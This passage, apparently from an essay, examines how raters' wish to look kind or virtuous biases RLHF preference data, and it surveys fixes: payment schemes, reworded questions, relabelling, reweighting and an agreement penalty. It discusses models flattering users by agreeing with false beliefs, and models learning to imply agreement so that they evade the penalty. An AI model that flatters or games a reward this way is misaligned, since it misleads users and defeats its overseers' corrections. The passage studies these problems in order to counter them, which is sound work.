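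But the method assumes that people start with the same beliefs about the population and differ only because of their own tastes. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses a related method to train language models, calls the assumption of shared beliefs the biggest barrier to using that method in practice. With ratings, the assumption could fail badly if raters are too cynical about one another. Suppose 60% sincerely prefer the warm response, but raters on average expect 75% to choose it. Choosing the warm response then earns ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, while choosing the blunt one earns 0.47. A rater who preferred the warm response and expected this result would make more money by lying.

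How a company turns scores into pay can also affect whether raters answer honestly. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that traditional schemes assume each extra point is worth the same to people. That is untrue if, for example, only the top scorers win a bonus, and a rater might then gamble on an unusual answer. They propose a scheme for two-option questions in which honesty is the best strategy for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one.

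Even a perfect payment scheme would have to outweigh the pleasure of looking or feeling kind. It also wouldn't correct self-deception, because it rewards people for reporting what they think they prefer. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) bypasses raters by using the truth serum to score a model's own answers during training. That might make the model less sycophantic, but it wouldn't show why people choose as they do.

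### Changing the question or the raters

A company that wants better ratings could start by asking raters a narrower question than "Which response is better?", even if it doesn't know exactly how much status matters.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training people, or changing the question they are asked, affects the basis on which they choose. Participants compared short routes taken by a vehicle that earned points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. They might prefer the route that earned more points or the one that reflected better decisions, and the researchers tried to encourage one basis or another. Training worked well on the original task, but when participants had to apply it to a new task, it no longer worked for one of the bases, possibly because they were tired. Changing only the question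 helped in some cases and had no clear effect in others.

Comparing chatbot responses is a different task, so these results are only a rough guide. They suggest that a new question is worth trying but may not be enough. The company could also ask raters separately which response is more accurate and which is kinder. Raters could then reward kindness without calling the kinder response more accurate, and the company could decide how much each should count. Raters would have to make roughly twice as many judgements.

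Raters should also be able to say that they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research showing that people without an opinion often invent one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that answers change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option. Not wanting to look ignorant is a status motive, so offering this option is an unusually easy way to reduce status signalling. However, raters may also use it to avoid difficult comparisons.

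Changing who rates can also help, but the right change depends on the bias. If flattery is the problem, companies could have strangers judge the responses, since the praise isn't aimed at them. However, strangers have to guess what the user wanted.

Displays of virtue need a different remedy, because a stranger can enjoy choosing a virtuous-sounding response as much as the user can. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters. If people from different backgrounds admire different virtues, their displays may partly cancel out when their ratings are combined.

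### Correcting labels that already exist

Companies can also correct the data they have. Movva and colleagues tried this on Chatbot Arena's votes against refusals. They ranked pairs by how clearly one response refused an unsafe request while the other complied, and reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of the clearest cases. They then trained a small reward model on the corrected data.

Correcting a fairly small number of the original votes raised the reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Scores for other abilities, such as maths and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. The initial score was well below chance, so training on the original votes had led the model to score unsafe responses higher than safe ones. The corrections reversed much of this effect, though the model still got more than half of the safety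 questions wrong.

The same corrections changed the leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A bias in ratings can therefore affect which models people think are best, as well as how companies train them.

Relabelling is harder to apply accurately to flattery than to the refusal pairs, which had a fairly obvious right answer, because praise is sometimes deserved. Reversing every label can also overcorrect. Suppose raters chose the response with praise in 550 of 1,000 otherwise equal pairs. Reversing all 1,000 labels would create an equally strong preference against praise, whereas reversing 50 of the 550 would leave an even split. The company would have to know that the pairs were otherwise equal in quality to know that 50 was the right number.

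A more selective audit separates comparisons about false claims from those about valid ones. The method Bhattacharjee and colleagues used to study sycophancy could show a company where its raters rewarded agreement with false claims, and the researchers suggest reweighting the data accordingly. If the agreeable response won 60 of 100 such comparisons, counting each win as two thirds of a vote would remove the preference. Comparisons about valid claims would keep their full weight, so the assistant could still learn to agree with people who are right.

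The audit depends on an AI grader's ability to identify false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched expert judgements on 92.9% of 99 unseen examples, which is good but leaves room for mistakes in a large dataset. They also gave religious and value-based claims their own category, so the grader doesn't have to classify them as true or false. That protects sincere moral views, but the audit then can't determine how much agreement with such views is too much.

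### Penalising agreement during training

If the ratings remain biased, a company can try to stop training from making the bias worse. Shapira and colleagues derive a way to do this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

One method starts with the assistant that ordinary training would produce and adds a rule that the trained assistant must not agree with users' false beliefs more often than the starting model did. Many possible assistants would obey this rule, so the method selects the one whose responses differ least from those of the ordinary assistant. The difference is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

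That assistant turns out to be the one that ordinary training would produce if agreeing with a false belief earned a lower reward:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \lambda A$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest penalty that works is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

As before, $\beta$ is how strongly training favours high rewards, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ for agreeing responses, and $m_0$ is the average for corrections.

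In the earlier example, corrections earn 0, nine in ten agreeing responses earn −0.5, and the tenth, which is charming, earns 2. The starting model agrees 30% of the time.

| Training strength (β) | $m_1/m_0$ | Agreement without a penalty | Penalty (λ) | Agreement with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 29.4% | 0 | 29.4% |
| 1 | 1.28 | 36% | 0.25 | 30% |
| 2 | 5.79 | 71% | 0.88 | 30% |

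Harder training needs a larger penalty, so one chosen for $\beta = 1$ would be much too small at $\beta = 2$.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computing power, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a version with one penalty for all false beliefs. This version keeps agreement from rising on average, though agreement may still rise on some prompts. They didn't test their penalty on an assistant, but they cite 2024 work by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses then produced less sycophancy.

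The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove the raters' bias. In the earlier example, false agreement fell from 30% to 17% instead of to 3%, yet the formula gives a penalty of zero because 17% is below the starting level.

A company would also need a reliable way to detect agreement, because models can agree by omission or selective emphasis. An assistant that loses reward for saying "you're right" may learn to imply it instead.

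Marking a true belief as false would hurt users who hold it. Suppose an assistant would normally agree with a correct claim 90% of the time, but the system marks the claim as false. With the penalty for $\beta = 2$, the odds of agreeing fall from 9 to about 1.55, so the assistant agrees only 61% of the time. Companies could reduce this risk by applying the penalty only when there is strong evidence that a claim is false, but this would let some flattery through.

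### Protecting care and sincere judgement

Privacy could make raters less concerned about their image, but also more careless. Some evidence comes from experiments in which journals told a randomly chosen group of scientific peer reviewers that their names would be revealed. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) pooled these trials in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. Named reviewers wrote slightly better reports, by 0.14 standard deviations, but were also less likely to recommend rejection, by enough to reduce a 50% rejection rate to about 36%.

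An audience therefore seems to have made reviewers a little more careful and considerably more lenient. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* describes a study in which signed reviews were also more courteous. Later research doesn't always find that signed reviews are better, and *The academic impact of Open Science* reports that naming reviewers has generally neutral to positive effects on quality. If raters behave similarly, privacy would make their work slightly worse at most, but could remove a good deal of politeness.

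A company may be able to avoid even that drawback by checking whether raters are careful without monitoring their preferences. It could mix in comparisons that have a clear right answer and let managers see how raters do on those, but hide their choices on everything else. Almog's control group worked under much the same arrangement, since the specialist saw their accuracy but not how they had reached it. The workers under closer observation spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate.

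Sincere moral judgement is harder to protect, because a correction that removes every preference for compassionate responses would also remove the sincere ones. The experiment comparing public and private ratings could help to determine how large the correction should be. Suppose a compassionate response wins 60% of comparisons in public and 55% in private. These win rates correspond to reward advantages of 0.41 and 0.20, so a correction for the audience's effect should subtract about 0.20 and leave the rest.

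A preference that persists when raters choose in private could still include some self-signalling. One that disappears isn't necessarily insincere, because some raters may think harder about other people's interests when they expect to justify their choices. To find out whether the public choices are sincere, researchers could show raters their public and private choices side by side and ask, preferably in private, which they would want an assistant to learn from.
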